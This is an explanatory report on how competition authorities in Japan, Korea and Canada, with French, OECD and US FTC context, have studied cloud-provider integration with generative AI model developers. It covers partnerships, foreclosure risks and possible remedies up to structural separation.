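# Competition authorities' studies of generative AI in Japan, Korea, Canada and Germany

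## What the authorities were studying, and what separation would mean

Generative AI is software that produces text, images, sound or video after learning from large collections of data. Most generative AI products run on a foundation model, a large AI model that is trained on broad data and can support many different products. Training one takes a great deal of compute, meaning the chips that do the calculations and the cloud services that rent them out. A few companies sell most of the world's cloud computing. Each now also develops foundation models, and some hold stakes in other developers.

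Competition authorities are the public bodies that police cartels, abuses of market power and mergers. Between 2024 and 2026, those of Japan, Korea and Canada published papers on generative AI, while Germany's addressed the subject mainly by reviewing individual deals. Most of the papers are market studies, which examine how a market works without accusing any firm of breaking the law. Some authorities began with a discussion paper, which sets out questions and provisional views and invites comments. One possible response to the overlap between cloud and models is structural separation, a rule or order that keeps the two businesses under different owners or in separate companies. Whether the findings support separation depends on what links the businesses and what harm that link does.

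### From chips to applications

The chain has four main layers: chips, cloud computing, models and applications. *Competition in Artificial Intelligence Infrastructure* (Jackson and Hogg, 2025), a paper for the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), cites estimates that Nvidia, an American chip designer, held over 80% of the market for graphics processors (GPUs) used in AI. Cloud providers buy the chips, install them in data centres with power, cooling and fast networks, and rent out the capacity. Amazon Web Services (AWS), Microsoft Azure and Google Cloud together have more than 60% of the world cloud market. Model developers need that capacity to train a model and to run it for as long as anyone uses it. Applications built on these models include chatbots, coding assistants and new functions in office software.

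France's competition authority, the Autorité de la concurrence, concluded in its Opinion 24-A-05 of 2024 that the cloud appeared to be the only way for all but a few very large companies to get enough computing power to train generative AI models. The large cloud providers also run marketplaces where business customers choose among models, including some of the providers' own. A cloud provider may therefore sell a developer its main input, distribute its models and compete with it at the same time.

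Economists call one firm's presence at several stages of supply vertical integration. A cloud firm can reach the model stage by developing its own models or by forming a partnership, which is an investment or supply agreement with a model developer that stops short of a takeover. Google designs its own AI chips, called tensor processing units, runs the data centres, trains the Gemini models in house and builds AI into Search and Android. Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, dates from 2019. Amazon and Google both invested in Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. Many firms use both routes, and Amazon and Microsoft, like Google, also develop their own models.

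### How the three partnerships worked

The most detailed evidence on these deals comes from the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) report *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025). The FTC legally compelled the five companies involved to answer its questions, and its staff read contracts and internal papers that ran to September 2024. Because the agency had to protect business secrets, staff often attribute a term to "at least one" partnership without naming it. The headline figures come from press reports and company statements up to January 2025.

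| Partnership | Reported investment | Reported commitment to spend on the investor's cloud | What the investor held |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft–OpenAI | $13.75 billion | "Billions" | A share of profits, reportedly capped at $92 billion |
| Amazon–Anthropic | $8 billion | At least $4 billion, before any commitment linked to the last $4 billion invested | Non-voting shares |
| Google–Anthropic | $2.55 billion | At least $3 billion | Non-voting shares |

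The cloud firm paid for a stake in the developer and a share of its later revenue, and the developer promised to spend much of that money on the investor's cloud. FTC staff call this circular spending. Anthropic's September 2023 contract, for example, reportedly required it to spend $4 billion on AWS over five years, as much as Amazon had invested before it doubled its stake in November 2024. In effect, the investor paid for its shares partly in computing capacity. Its risk was also smaller than the headline sums suggest. One cloud firm noted internally that if its partner ran out of money, it could resell the machines or use them itself. One company had said publicly that separate teams handled the investment and the cloud contract, but internal documents suggested to staff that several companies saw the two as linked.

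In return, the developer got discounted compute, help from the cloud firm's engineers and access to its business customers. In 2020, Microsoft announced that it had also built a supercomputer for OpenAI's exclusive use.

The investors' rights went beyond those of an ordinary shareholder. Microsoft had an observer on OpenAI's board until July 2024 and was its exclusive cloud provider. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, said in 2023 that if OpenAI disappeared, Microsoft had "all of the rights to continue the innovation". In at least one partnership the developer could not, in practice, release a new model through its own service before the model was on the partner's cloud. Depending on the deal, cloud firms also received customer counts, weekly revenue trends, details of how the developer built its models, and model outputs that they planned to use in training their own. This information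 matters more because all three investors make models that may compete with their partners'.

Those terms are now about two years old, and the deals have since changed. By November 2025, Jackson and Hogg noted, Microsoft and OpenAI had updated their agreement, and OpenAI was buying huge amounts of compute from other companies. It had signed a five-year cloud contract with Oracle worth $300 billion. Nvidia planned to invest up to $100 billion in OpenAI as OpenAI installed Nvidia's systems, and the chip designer AMD had given OpenAI an option on 10% of AMD's shares as part of a supply deal. Microsoft was no longer OpenAI's only source of compute, whatever its contract still guaranteed. Chip makers, like cloud firms before them, were now offering customers money or shares to win their business. Anthropic had named AWS its primary training partner when Amazon invested the second $4 billion.

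### How integration can hurt rivals and help customers

Foreclosure means shutting rivals out of a market by denying them inputs or customers. Here the obvious input is compute. A cloud firm with an interest in one developer might refuse chips to the others, make them wait or charge them more. Refusing a developer loses the rent it would have paid, so it is profitable only if enough of that developer's users move to the favoured model. A cloud firm that owns the favoured model outright keeps all of that gain, while an investor gets its share plus any extra cloud fees the partner pays. When chips are so scarce that a cloud firm can rent every one to somebody else, turning a rival away costs it almost nothing. Jackson and Hogg point out that in a fast-growing market, a firm may also accept a loss today to face fewer competitors later.

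FTC staff documented the shortage. In 2023 one cloud firm wrote internally that it could not serve a growing number of start-ups that needed GPUs in short bursts and could not sign long contracts. Staff also cited an internal complaint that a few large customers on steep discounts were taking a disproportionate share of scarce GPUs. This is evidence that small developers could not get enough GPUs, but it does not establish that a cloud firm withheld them to protect a partner. Staff did not draw that conclusion, having heard from five companies and none of their competitors.

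Foreclosure can also affect rival cloud providers. An exclusive contract with a leading developer denies them a very large customer, which makes it harder for them to grow and leaves all developers with fewer providers to choose from.

A separate concern is tying, the supply of one product only together with another. A cloud firm with market power could bundle its own model with its computing services, leaving independent developers to compete with a model the customer already has. A precedent is the European Commission's €4.34 billion fine on Google in 2018 for tying its search engine and browser to the Android operating system. The Autorité de la concurrence reported similar concern about AI tools built into smartphones.

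Even without a refusal or a tie, switching costs may keep customers where they are. Moving to another chip, cloud or model takes money, time and engineering. OpenAI agreed in July 2019 to move its services to Azure, and a change in its public code suggested that the move was still under way 17 months later. Nvidia's programming software, CUDA, works only with Nvidia's chips, and Amazon offers its own chips only through its own cloud, which ties the choice of chip to the choice of cloud. Google has begun to loosen that link. The OECD's *Summary of Discussion of the Roundtable on Competition in AI infrastructure* (2026), the record of a December 2025 meeting of officials and economists, includes an expert's observation that Google had moved to sell its latest AI chip to outside customers.

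The case for integration rests on the same links. When separate companies supply the chips, the cloud and the model, each adds a profit margin and the customer pays them all. A single owner has reason to charge only one, which economists call the removal of double marginalisation. A firm also takes less risk in building a data centre if it knows its own models will fill it. Cloud firms that design chips provide some of the little competition Nvidia faces. Partnerships have funded new entrants. OpenAI and Anthropic could train leading models without first building data centres, and cloud firms were by far their largest sources of money and compute.

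If developers could have raised the same capital and rented the same chips without exclusivity or a duty to share information, those terms did little for customers. If they could not, a ban might have left the market with fewer developers. FTC staff said that it was not clear from what they had seen whether developers could have done so.

### A scale of remedies

An authority's mildest response is to monitor the market, talk to the firms in it and hire people who understand the technology. It can also press for disclosure of deals, or encourage governments to offer public supercomputers as an alternative to commercial clouds.

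Behavioural remedies are orders about a firm's conduct, such as giving access or ending a tie between products, that leave its ownership unchanged. An access duty would oblige a cloud or chip firm to supply rivals on fair, reasonable and non-discriminatory terms, as telephone monopolies have often had to. An interoperability duty would require it to make its products work with those of other firms. Jackson and Hogg see difficulties with both. A "fair" price is hard to determine when the supplier has spent so heavily on research, and a standard set too early may entrench the dominant firm's technology.

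Most real examples come from merger control, an authority's review of acquisitions, which covers only deals that meet legal thresholds. When the chip firm Broadcom bought the software maker VMware in 2023, the European Commission accepted promises on interoperability and the separation of the teams that certify hardware and software. Because those teams stayed inside one company, this was still a behavioural remedy, a promise about conduct that someone has to monitor for years. China's authority imposed comparable conditions in 2020 on Nvidia's purchase of Mellanox, a maker of network equipment, and later reportedly opened a case over possible breaches.

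A divestiture, the forced sale of a business or assets, needs less supervision afterwards. Korea required one in March 2025 when Synopsys, which makes chip-design software, took over Ansys. That is a weak precedent for separating a supplier from its customer, because the sale covered products in which the two companies competed directly, and the Korean authority dismissed the concern that the merged firm would bundle its tools to exclude others. The abandoned merger of Nvidia and Arm is a closer precedent, although it would have joined two separate companies and so did not involve breaking one up. Arm licenses chip designs to Nvidia's competitors, and the two sides gave up the deal in 2022 after several authorities objected that Nvidia could restrict those licences.

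Separating cloud from models would go further than any of this. Google would have to sell or spin off either its cloud or the business that builds Gemini. For Microsoft and OpenAI, selling the stake and ending special rights might be enough, but Microsoft would still have its own models, so a rule aimed only at partnerships would leave it with both a cloud and models. A developer would still need compute after the separation, and unless the order also covered contracts, it could sign a long exclusive contract with its former cloud partner or owner.

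A market study normally imposes none of these remedies. Jackson and Hogg explain that in many countries it can end only in recommendations, but that several have a stronger instrument, the market investigation, which lets an authority intervene without first proving a breach of the law. Elsewhere, an order has to come from a merger review, an infringement case or new legislation. The FTC staff report proposed no remedy.

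### What France and the OECD recommended

The Autorité de la concurrence observed that Microsoft and Google's parent, Alphabet, were present along the entire chain. It warned that integrated firms could withhold chips or data from competing developers and favour their own models, and it suggested that authorities should sometimes analyse whole ecosystems of products instead of one market at a time. It said minority stakes can give a start-up money and technology, but may also soften competition between the start-up and its investor or lock one of them in.

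Its recommendations were modest by comparison, and most required no new law. The authority asked the European Commission to consider whether cloud marketplaces for models should fall under the Digital Markets Act, the EU law that restricts in advance what the largest platforms may do. It also wanted closer scrutiny of the free cloud credits that providers give start-ups, more openness about minority investments, and public supercomputers that private firms could use for a fee. The summary of the opinion contains no proposal to separate cloud from models.

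Judging by the published record, nobody raised separation at the OECD's roundtable on 4 December 2025 either, and Jackson and Hogg had not proposed it in their background note for the meeting. Helena Perrone, an economist at Toulouse Business School, told delegates that market power in AI came mainly from access to chips and compute, and that partnerships could have effects similar to mergers. Marc Bourreau of Télécom Paris thought cloud markets were generally less concentrated than the AI chip market and favoured measures to make switching easier. In its *Executive Summary of the Roundtable on Competition in Artificial Intelligence Infrastructure* (2026), the OECD secretariat listed interoperability, clear terms of access and public compute among the possible safeguards.

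One more study may belong to this group. Digital Policy Alert's *Fair Trade Commission published report and policy statement on generative AI*, an entry in a database of digital regulation, gives the date as 18 March 2026 and mentions a consultation from July to September 2025. The commission is probably Taiwan's. Taiwan's delegation had told the roundtable about a completed consultation in which some respondents feared that dominant AI firms would extend their power into neighbouring markets.

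Jackson and Hogg give a reason for the reluctance to go beyond access and interoperability. The economists Andrei Hagiu and Julian Wright expect that at least seven large companies may end up competing at several layers of the chain, because each has an interest in making the layers where it is weak cheap and plentiful. On that view, integration creates rivals for the integrated firms. Jackson and Hogg do not endorse the forecast, but they conclude that authorities may need stronger evidence before intervening, both that firms are likely to block access or distort competition and that ordinary enforcement would come too late.

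## Japan: three reports and a growing list of possible violations

The Japan Fair Trade Commission (JFTC) has looked for evidence of this kind in three rounds. In October 2024 it published a discussion paper, *Generative AI and Competition*, and asked for comments. It received 712, from companies, trade associations and consumers, and interviewed about 50 companies, experts and public bodies in Japan and abroad. These led to a market study, *Report Regarding Generative AI ver. 1.0* (2025), numbered because the JFTC meant to keep revising it. Ver. 2.0 followed on 16 April 2026, after about 30 further interviews. Yamada and Shindo, two lawyers at Anderson Mori & Tomotsune, explain in their digest, *On the JFTC's Generative AI Market Study Report ver. 2.0* (2026), that the new version merges the two earlier texts, updates the market overview and rearranges the legal analysis.

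The JFTC saw a young, fast-growing market, citing an industry estimate that generative AI in Japan would grow from ¥118.8 billion in 2023 to almost ¥1.8 trillion in 2030. In ver. 1.0 it found that developers were competing hard, although companies with Big Tech's money had the advantage. Few comments described specific misconduct, but a fair number expressed worries about the future. In that report the JFTC analysed two broad kinds of conduct under the Antimonopoly Act, Japan's competition law, and in ver. 2.0 it described six narrower ones. Nobody had complained about two of the six.

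### Chips and clouds

The JFTC put Nvidia's share of the global GPU market at about 80%. Japan's note for the December 2025 OECD roundtable cites a June 2023 paper by Bruegel, a Brussels think tank, for that figure, which the JFTC was still using in ver. 1.0 two years after the paper. The figure also covers only GPUs, not Google's tensor processing units. Nvidia clearly leads, but the figure is too old and too narrow to show whether its lead is shrinking.

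The JFTC attributes Nvidia's lead partly to the speed of its chips and partly to the standard software libraries programmers use to build models, which work best on those chips. When the JFTC wrote the discussion paper, worldwide demand for GPUs exceeded supply. By June 2025 production had risen and the chips had become easier to get, so a cloud provider had more to lose by turning a developer away.

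Training a model requires enormous numbers of parallel calculations. GPUs do this well, and Nvidia's are the usual choice. Inference, which means running a trained model to answer requests, generally needs less computing power and is best done on fast chips that use little electricity. Big Tech companies, established chip makers and start-ups all make chips for inference, and the JFTC found more active competition there than in training. A Japanese developer may therefore have a real choice of chips for serving users but very little for training a large model.

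Only a few developers own the compute they use, and the rest rent it. The JFTC had already studied cloud services in 2022, when AWS, Microsoft and Google were gaining market share, according to Japan's note to the OECD on that study. In ver. 1.0 it reported that the three had a high share of the Japanese market for GPU cloud services, though the JFTC's summary contains no percentage. Korea's authority made a similar finding in its own country. In ver. 2.0, according to Yamada and Shindo, the JFTC expects AWS, Azure and Google Cloud to keep their strong position in Japan.

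Companies gave the JFTC conflicting accounts of how hard it is to switch chips or cloud providers. Some said switching takes a great deal of money and labour, while others said it is easy. Some cloud providers said they compete by making it simpler. The JFTC itself noted that leaving a cloud provider costs extra when a chip is available only through that provider.

The JFTC discussed AI cloud services in ver. 1.0 mainly in connection with switching costs. In ver. 2.0 it also lists them beside chips as a form of compute, because many developers rent servers that a cloud provider has already set up for AI work, though they may also buy chips from Nvidia. Yamada and Shindo read the change as a description of a supply chain within compute, with the makers of chips and chip software upstream and data centre operators and AI cloud providers downstream. On that view, AI cloud is a market with its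 own leading firms, and a company that sells no chips can still control developers' access to them.

The JFTC was less certain that companies strong in compute would also be strong in models. General-purpose language models need so much compute, data and expertise that rich companies have an advantage. Japanese companies and start-ups often take another firm's foundation model instead and improve its Japanese or adapt it to a field such as medicine or finance. They avoid the most expensive training this way, but depend on a model supplier as well as a cloud provider. Interviewees disagreed about how much Big Tech benefits from its data, and some specialists had left the large companies for start-ups. The JFTC also thought the market might change considerably with more efficient techniques such as distillation, in which a small model learns from the outputs of a large one.

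### Six kinds of conduct

None of the six kinds of conduct in ver. 2.0 is illegal in itself. The JFTC tests each of them for the risk of foreclosure. The company must have a strong position in some market, and its conduct must make it hard for competitors or newcomers to find other suppliers or customers, so that their costs rise or they lose the incentive to enter or to develop new products. If this threatens to exclude them or reduce their business opportunities, the company may be breaking the law, even if no competitor has left the market. The JFTC also accepts that combining functions is a normal way to innovate and sell, so a bundle that leaves competitors with enough customers passes the test.

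| Conduct | Qualification | Market at risk | Complaints? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A strong provider of a mobile operating system restricts rival app developers' access to software that its own apps use to reach its on-device AI model | None beyond the general test | Mobile apps that use that model | Yes |
| The same kind of provider lets this software work only with its own on-device model | Only if developers then find it hard to use independent models by another route | Mobile apps that use on-device models | Yes |
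| A company with a strong digital service builds its own AI model or application into it | Only if the service and the AI are separate products | AI models and AI applications | Yes |
| Such a company prevents users from using a competitor's model within the service, for example by limiting technical connections | Only if the company lacks a good technical or similar reason, or goes further than the reason requires | AI models | Yes |
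| A strong cloud provider builds its own AI into its cloud service | None beyond the general test | Generative AI, with no layer specified | No |
| A company strong in generative AI charges excessive licence fees only to users of competing clouds | The fee must be unfairly high | Cloud services | No |

The complaints about mobile phones concern on-device models, which are small enough to run on the phone without a connection to a data centre. Apps reach these models through software from the operating system's maker. A foreign company told the JFTC that a model developer without access to this software would have to make costly adaptations of its own. A foreign model developer replied that independent models run on phones with the help of other tools, and that phone makers and app developers had already released some. They disagree about whether the other tools are good enough, which the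 JFTC made a condition in the second row of the table. Companies that the JFTC has designated under the Smartphone Software Competition Act may breach that law too. The JFTC made the designations on 31 March 2025, according to Wolters Kluwer's *Main Developments in Competition Law and Policy 2025*.

On AI within existing digital services, a foreign model developer complained that a competitor would gain a large advantage in distribution by selling its own AI as part of products that already dominate among business customers. A Japanese developer feared that customers would hesitate to replace the built-in AI because it already works with their other applications and security systems. Another Japanese developer considered such bundling unavoidable, since companies naturally put their own products into their own services and supporting other platforms costs money. But it thought it important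 that users have an alternative within the same service or platform. A foreign developer that builds AI into its business software said the AI was an improved function, not a separate product. If the JFTC agreed, it could not prohibit the integration as tying.

These complaints are serious enough to justify further inquiry, but they come from competitors with something to gain. The published excerpts also contain forecasts but no count of lost customers.

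The two kinds of conduct without a complaint, bundling and licence fees, are the ones most closely connected with owning both cloud and models. A provider that bundled the two would use its strength in cloud to promote its own model, although Yamada and Shindo note that the JFTC does not specify which layer of the generative AI market would suffer. If businesses could hardly do without a company's model, the company could charge higher licence fees for it on other clouds and so draw customers to its own cloud, even if competitors offered cheaper or better computing.

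The six do not include a refusal to supply chips or cloud capacity, although the JFTC had raised access to GPUs in the discussion paper and the Autorité de la concurrence had warned of the same danger. The JFTC has also not made a separate case against partnerships, which it said in ver. 1.0 might strengthen or weaken competition. Its specific concern was that a company might use a partnership to keep scarce specialists for itself, with much the same effect as buying the business. It has received no complaint about that.

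### The Microsoft investigation

The JFTC has come closest to testing one of these concerns in a case against Microsoft, whose Japanese subsidiary it inspected on 25 February 2026. According to informed sources cited in *Microsoft Japan Raided for Alleged Biz Obstruction* (Jiji Press, 2026), the JFTC suspected that Microsoft had told corporate customers that clouds other than Azure would cause problems, made its office package Microsoft 365 unavailable on them, and charged higher fees to customers who used clouds such as Google's or Amazon's. The company said it was cooperating.

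The JFTC asked outsiders for information on 4 March, according to MLex's *Japan watchdog calls for input on Microsoft cloud, software practices* (2026). The investigation covers Microsoft and its Japanese and Irish subsidiaries, according to GRC Report's *Japan Opens Antitrust Investigation Into Microsoft Over Cloud Licensing Practices*. The software includes Microsoft 365, Windows Server, the database product SQL Server and the programming tool Visual Studio. The JFTC suspects that Microsoft restricted the use of these products on competing clouds or made it more expensive, but stressed that it had not yet established a violation.

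The suspected method is almost the same as the licensing practice in the last row of the table, except that the named products are business software, not AI models. In *Big Tech generative AI practices emerge as antitrust concerns, Japan study finds*, Sakamaki (2026) writes that the JFTC cited this investigation when it warned that dominant cloud providers' AI products and licences could shut out competitors. The JFTC seems to have reasoned partly by analogy, from what it suspects Microsoft of doing with established software to what a company might do with AI.

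The investigation was still open on 29 May 2026, when Sakamaki published *Japan Microsoft probe follows cloud concerns identified in 2022 JFTC report* and described the investigation as a move from studying cloud competition to enforcing the law. No decision appears to have followed by early December 2026.

### Whether the concerns run ahead of the evidence

The most direct challenge to the JFTC's approach came during the consultation on the discussion paper. Manne, Auer and colleagues (2024) made it in *Comments on the JFTC's Call for Information on Generative AI and Competition*, written for the International Center for Law and Economics, a law and economic policy research centre. They argued that competition law should rest on clear rules, established precedents, a record of evidence and sound economic analysis. The discussion paper could hardly meet that standard, since the JFTC was still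 asking whether the potential problems it described existed.

The lack of complaints to the JFTC supports the objection on several points. Nobody reported a specific restriction on access to chips. A foreign chip company said it would not want to restrict access because, if it supplied only a few customers and they left, it would be finished. That is a plausible reason for an independent chip maker to sell widely, but a weaker one for a cloud provider with its own model to favour. The JFTC had also asked about models that favour their owner's products and about companies that use AI to set prices in parallel. By ver. 2.0 it still had no complaints about either.

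The objection is less convincing for AI built into existing services, where companies described actual products and disputed their effects. A lack of complaints is also weaker evidence in the cloud market, because a developer that rents its compute from one of three large providers has reason to be careful about accusing them. A small developer may also not know whether a provider turned it away because chips were scarce or to protect a model. The 2022 cloud study is another reason to be patient with early warnings, since the Microsoft investigation followed almost four years later, although nobody yet knows whether it will end in a finding against the company.

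The JFTC's response has been proportionate to this record. It has published its interpretation of the law, set up an online form for further information and continued the study. A company that integrates AI for good reasons may still hesitate if the JFTC lists its conduct as a possible violation, and this drawback is greatest for the two practices nobody has reported.

### What the Antimonopoly Act allows

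No proposal to separate cloud from models appears in the JFTC's summary of ver. 1.0, the digest by Yamada and Shindo, or Japan's account to the OECD of the discussion paper. The JFTC promised to act against specific violations, including kinds it had not listed, and to work with ministries and foreign authorities.

Under Article 7 of the Antimonopoly Act, the JFTC can go further and order a company to transfer part of its business to end private monopolisation, which means excluding or controlling other companies in a way that substantially harms competition. The JFTC considers that all six kinds of conduct could amount to private monopolisation. But the order must be necessary to end the violation. If the violation is an excessive licence fee, charging a fair fee would end it, and the JFTC would have to explain why the company should also transfer its cloud business. Several of the six could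 also count as unfair trade practices, such as tying, which are easier to establish. For these, Article 20 lets the JFTC order a company to stop the conduct, delete contract terms or take other necessary steps, but does not mention transferring a business.

Article 8-4 of the same law lets the JFTC order a transfer without a violation if there is a "monopolistic situation". This exists only in a market worth more than ¥100 billion a year where one company has over half of sales or two together have over three quarters. Entry must also be very difficult, prices must have risen sharply or barely fallen over a long period, and the company must have unusually high profits or selling costs. The JFTC cannot use the power if the transfer would make it hard for the company to stay competitive internationally, or if a milder measure would restore competition. No order under this article is known.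 Judging by the world cloud market, two of the three large providers are unlikely to have over three quarters of sales between them unless their shares in Japan are much higher. Nvidia comes closer on market share, but breaking it up would not separate cloud from models.

Merger control offers another route. Japan's second note to the OECD, *Co-operative Antitrust in Remedy Design* (2025), gives the transfer of a business as an example of a remedy that merging companies may offer to win approval. The JFTC cleared 13 mergers with remedies in the five fiscal years to March 2025. *Economic Law, Lecture 13* (Nakagawa, 2026), a handout for students at Hokkaido University, quotes the Japanese guidelines on mergers between suppliers and customers. Under these, such mergers normally do not restrain competition substantially, but they may if the merged group trades only within itself and leaves others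 without supplies or customers. A cloud provider's purchase of a model developer could raise that problem. If the cloud provider develops a model itself, as Google did with Gemini, there is no merger to review.

In recent cases against large technology companies, the JFTC has settled for changes in conduct. In 2025 it ordered Google to stop imposing conditions on Android phone makers that favoured its app store, according to Agence France-Presse's *Japan fair trade commission raids Microsoft Japan over antitrust concerns* (2026). In November 2026 it approved Amazon's plan to relax its rules on sellers' prices, according to Nippon.com's *Japan FTC Approves Amazon Plan to Ease Seller Pricing Rules* (2026). Japanese law calls this a commitment procedure. The company proposes its own remedy, and if the JFTC finds it sufficient, the case ends without a finding of a violation. Since July 2024,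 the JFTC's policy has been to use outside experts to check that companies keep such promises. If the Microsoft case ended this way, the JFTC could approve a separation of businesses only if Microsoft had offered one.

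## Korea and Canada: integrated suppliers, partnerships and the reach of merger law

The Korea Fair Trade Commission (KFTC) started from which companies own which layers, whereas the JFTC sorted its concerns by type of conduct. The KFTC published a market study, *Generative AI and Competition*, on 17 December 2024 after surveying some 50 firms. Korea later summarised the findings in two notes to the OECD. Its note for the December 2025 roundtable covers chips and cloud, and its note on *Artificial Intelligence and Competitive Dynamics in Downstream Markets* (2025) covers the services built on them.

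### Korea: the advantages of size

The KFTC named Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Meta as vertically integrated across the generative AI chain. Some of them supply essential inputs, such as computing capacity, to AI companies whose services compete with their own. The KFTC explained that large companies could enter the other stages more easily because they already had cloud businesses, capital and technical skill. Many start-ups work at the last stage, where they can build a service on someone else's foundation model.

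The KFTC says these companies benefit from economies of scale, meaning that average cost falls as output grows. A cloud provider has to pay for chips and data centres up front, and a foundation model needs vast computing power and data however many people use it. It says they also benefit from economies of scope, where one activity makes another cheaper. A cloud provider that designs its own chips gets them sooner and pays less. An integrated company can also collect data from its users and use it to improve its services, which attracts more users.

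This explains why few companies can compete at the top of the chain, but it is not evidence that they exclude anyone. It also gives limited support to putting cloud and model businesses under separate owners. Both businesses would still be large after a split, so they would keep their economies of scale and entry would remain expensive. The split would remove both the savings from running them together and the cloud provider's reason to favour its own model.

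Korea has its own cloud providers, including Naver Cloud, KT Cloud and NHN Cloud. But the KFTC described a market centred on AWS, Microsoft and Google, which find it easier to build AI infrastructure and have a large share, though Korea's note contains no percentage. The KFTC thought the domestic providers might catch up somewhat if they obtained more AI chips and if more customers spread their work over several clouds. Nvidia leads in chips, and the KFTC called for close monitoring of how GPUs are sold and allocated.

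The KFTC acknowledged that it based its list of possible harms partly on hypothetical scenarios and partly on concerns in the industry. In theory, a company with market power over chips or computing capacity could harm competition by controlling prices, quantities or other terms. Korea's notes contain no example of a cloud provider doing this to a model developer. More than 90% of the surveyed firms called the market for AI services competitive or somewhat competitive, but that stage has the most start-ups, so their answer is weak evidence about competition in cloud computing.

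The KFTC was also cautious about bundling. It described the practice as common, citing Microsoft's sale of its AI assistant Copilot with Microsoft 365 and Windows. It was concerned about dominant companies that force business partners to take the second product. In 2024 it acted against an e-commerce platform that had manipulated its search rankings to favour at least 64,250 of its own products. Like an integrated cloud provider, the platform competed with companies that depended on it. The KFTC imposed remedies and a provisional fine of 140 billion won and referred the case to prosecutors. Korea's account includes no order to separate the platform from its own product business.

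### Korea: partnerships and small developers

The KFTC was more concerned about gaps in the law on partnerships. Some partnerships fall outside the traditional scope of merger control but can have similar effects to a merger. Germany's authority has had to consider the same problem under its own thresholds. The KFTC concluded that these "new forms of business combinations" called for appropriate policy responses, but in its account to the OECD it did not say whether that meant a lower threshold, a duty to notify or something else.

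The KFTC's merger criteria already address a related difficulty, how to assess a start-up with important research but few sales. The KFTC can treat closely related research as a separate "innovation market" and measure each company's share by its research spending, specialised assets or patents. It then considers whether the merged company could cut back on research and would have reason to, and whether enough other innovators would remain. A cloud provider's purchase of a model developer could therefore raise concerns even if the developer had almost no revenue in Korea. But these criteria apply only if the deal counts as a merger, and a supply contract with a share of profits may not.

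### What the KFTC required of Synopsys and Ansys

Since 2021 the KFTC has reviewed four major mergers related to AI chips. It approved three without conditions, including the chip designer AMD's acquisition of shares in the server maker ZT Systems. It required divestitures in the fourth, Synopsys's takeover of Ansys in March 2025.

Synopsys and Ansys were the two largest suppliers of optical software, photonics software and software that analyses a chip design's power consumption, with a combined share above 50% in each market. Customers were reluctant to switch to other suppliers, and the high cost of research deterred newcomers. The KFTC concluded that the merged company would probably be able to raise prices or worsen its terms. It required Ansys to sell its power-analysis assets and Synopsys to sell its optical and photonics assets. The companies had proposed divestitures themselves under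 a procedure introduced in August 2024, and the KFTC consulted competitors and customers before settling the details.

It also examined three ways in which the merged company might exclude competitors, and dismissed all three concerns. The company could not bundle Synopsys's reusable chip designs with Ansys's tools, because the two are sold under different business models. The company could bundle the software tools and had an incentive to do so, but competitors could offer similar bundles, and customers tended to combine the best tools from different suppliers. The company would not gain from making its tools incompatible with others, because international bodies set the standards and competitors could retaliate.

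The same tests could produce a different result for a merger between a cloud provider and a model developer. AWS, Microsoft and Google can each respond to a competitor's bundle of cloud services and models with their own, but an independent developer has no cloud to add to its model. Much would depend on whether customers choose cloud and model separately. The KFTC said that future reviews should consider whether a few companies could use their power in AI infrastructure to strengthen their position further down the chain. Synopsys–Ansys does not show what the KFTC would do if it found that a supplier could foreclose its customers.

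In Korea's two notes, neither the KFTC nor any company it surveyed proposes separating cloud services from models. As in Japan, merger control would not reach a model that a cloud provider developed itself. An order to separate Gemini from Google's cloud would therefore need another legal basis, which the notes do not identify.

The KFTC has since turned to services, and on 21 May 2026 it began a survey of 29 developers of AI services and 17 companies that build AI into their products, according to *KFTC Launches a Fact-Finding Survey on AI Services Market* (2026), an update by the law firm BKL. The survey covers how companies integrate AI and whether they have experienced anti-competitive or unfair practices. The KFTC had earlier indicated that it would also ask how open devices and operating systems are, a question close to the JFTC's concerns about mobile phones. It planned to publish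 the results by the end of 2026 in a report called *AI Downstream Markets and Competition*.

### Canada: the Bureau's questions

Canada's Competition Bureau has so far asked for views but has not reached findings like the KFTC's. It opened its consultation on 20 March 2024 with a discussion paper, *Artificial intelligence and competition* (2024), in which it said it was not predicting outcomes or making recommendations.

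The Bureau described the markets for cloud computing and AI chips as highly concentrated, with a few large companies dominant in each. High costs and a shortage of GPUs made entry harder. A start-up would probably have to get computing capacity from a large company that might also compete with it in developing AI. The Bureau based this description on existing research and asked respondents whether it matched what they saw in Canada.

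The Bureau said that an integrated company might exclude such a competitor by refusing to supply it or through a margin squeeze, in which the supplier leaves too small a gap between the price of an input and the price of the finished product. For example, if a cloud provider sells a service for $10 and charges a competitor $9 for the computing needed to offer the same service, a competitor that matches that price has $1 left to cover everything else. The Bureau did not report a case of either practice.

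The Bureau said that any merger involving a supplier of compute could warrant additional scrutiny because these markets were already so concentrated. A merger between a supplier and its customer would be a concern if it made the merged company more able or more willing to cut competitors off. The Bureau also warned that large companies might buy emerging competitors to prevent competition. It did not discuss remedies for such mergers. It advised policymakers to rely on market forces where possible and otherwise to intervene as little as necessary, for example by making it easier to switch between models or improving access to compute.

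### Canada: what the respondents said

The Bureau received 28 submissions and summarised them in *Consultation on Artificial Intelligence and Competition: What We Heard* in January 2025. Participation was voluntary, unlike in the FTC's study, where companies had to respond.

The large cloud companies defended their partnerships. Hemmadi (2024), in *Tech giants say they're a boon to AI development*, reported that Amazon saw intense competition at every level and no need for new AI-specific rules. Microsoft argued that start-ups gain money, credibility and sometimes computing capacity, while the larger partner can build on their innovations. The Canadian Anti-Monopoly Project, a think tank, called some of these deals "acquisitions by stealth" and wanted the Bureau to examine whether they were really mergers. Salesforce, which sells business software, feared that customers would have to use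 a particular cloud to get a particular model. It had its own interest as an investor in the Canadian model developer Cohere.

Other respondents doubted there was a problem to solve. Omaar (2024), in *Comments to the Competition Bureau Canada on Artificial Intelligence and Competition*, found no clear evidence of market failure, substantial barriers to entry or exclusionary practices. The trade association NetChoice (2024) pointed to OpenAI and DeepMind as newcomers that had often surpassed established companies. Those examples give its argument little support, because Google owns DeepMind and OpenAI depended on Microsoft for money and compute. The Canadian Chamber of Commerce (2024) considered concern about access to compute premature, because the 2024 federal budget had set aside money to improve access.

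In Canada's note to the OECD's Global Forum on Competition (2025), the Bureau summarizes this disagreement. Some respondents said that partnerships give start-ups resources they could not otherwise obtain. Others feared that exclusive agreements and acquisitions would limit competitors' access to the same resources. The law firm Baker McKenzie's alert *Canada: Competition Bureau releases report from public consultation about effects of AI on competition* adds that several respondents named exclusive agreements between cloud providers and major developers of language models. Neither summary gives the number of developers refused capacity or the amount of business they lost.

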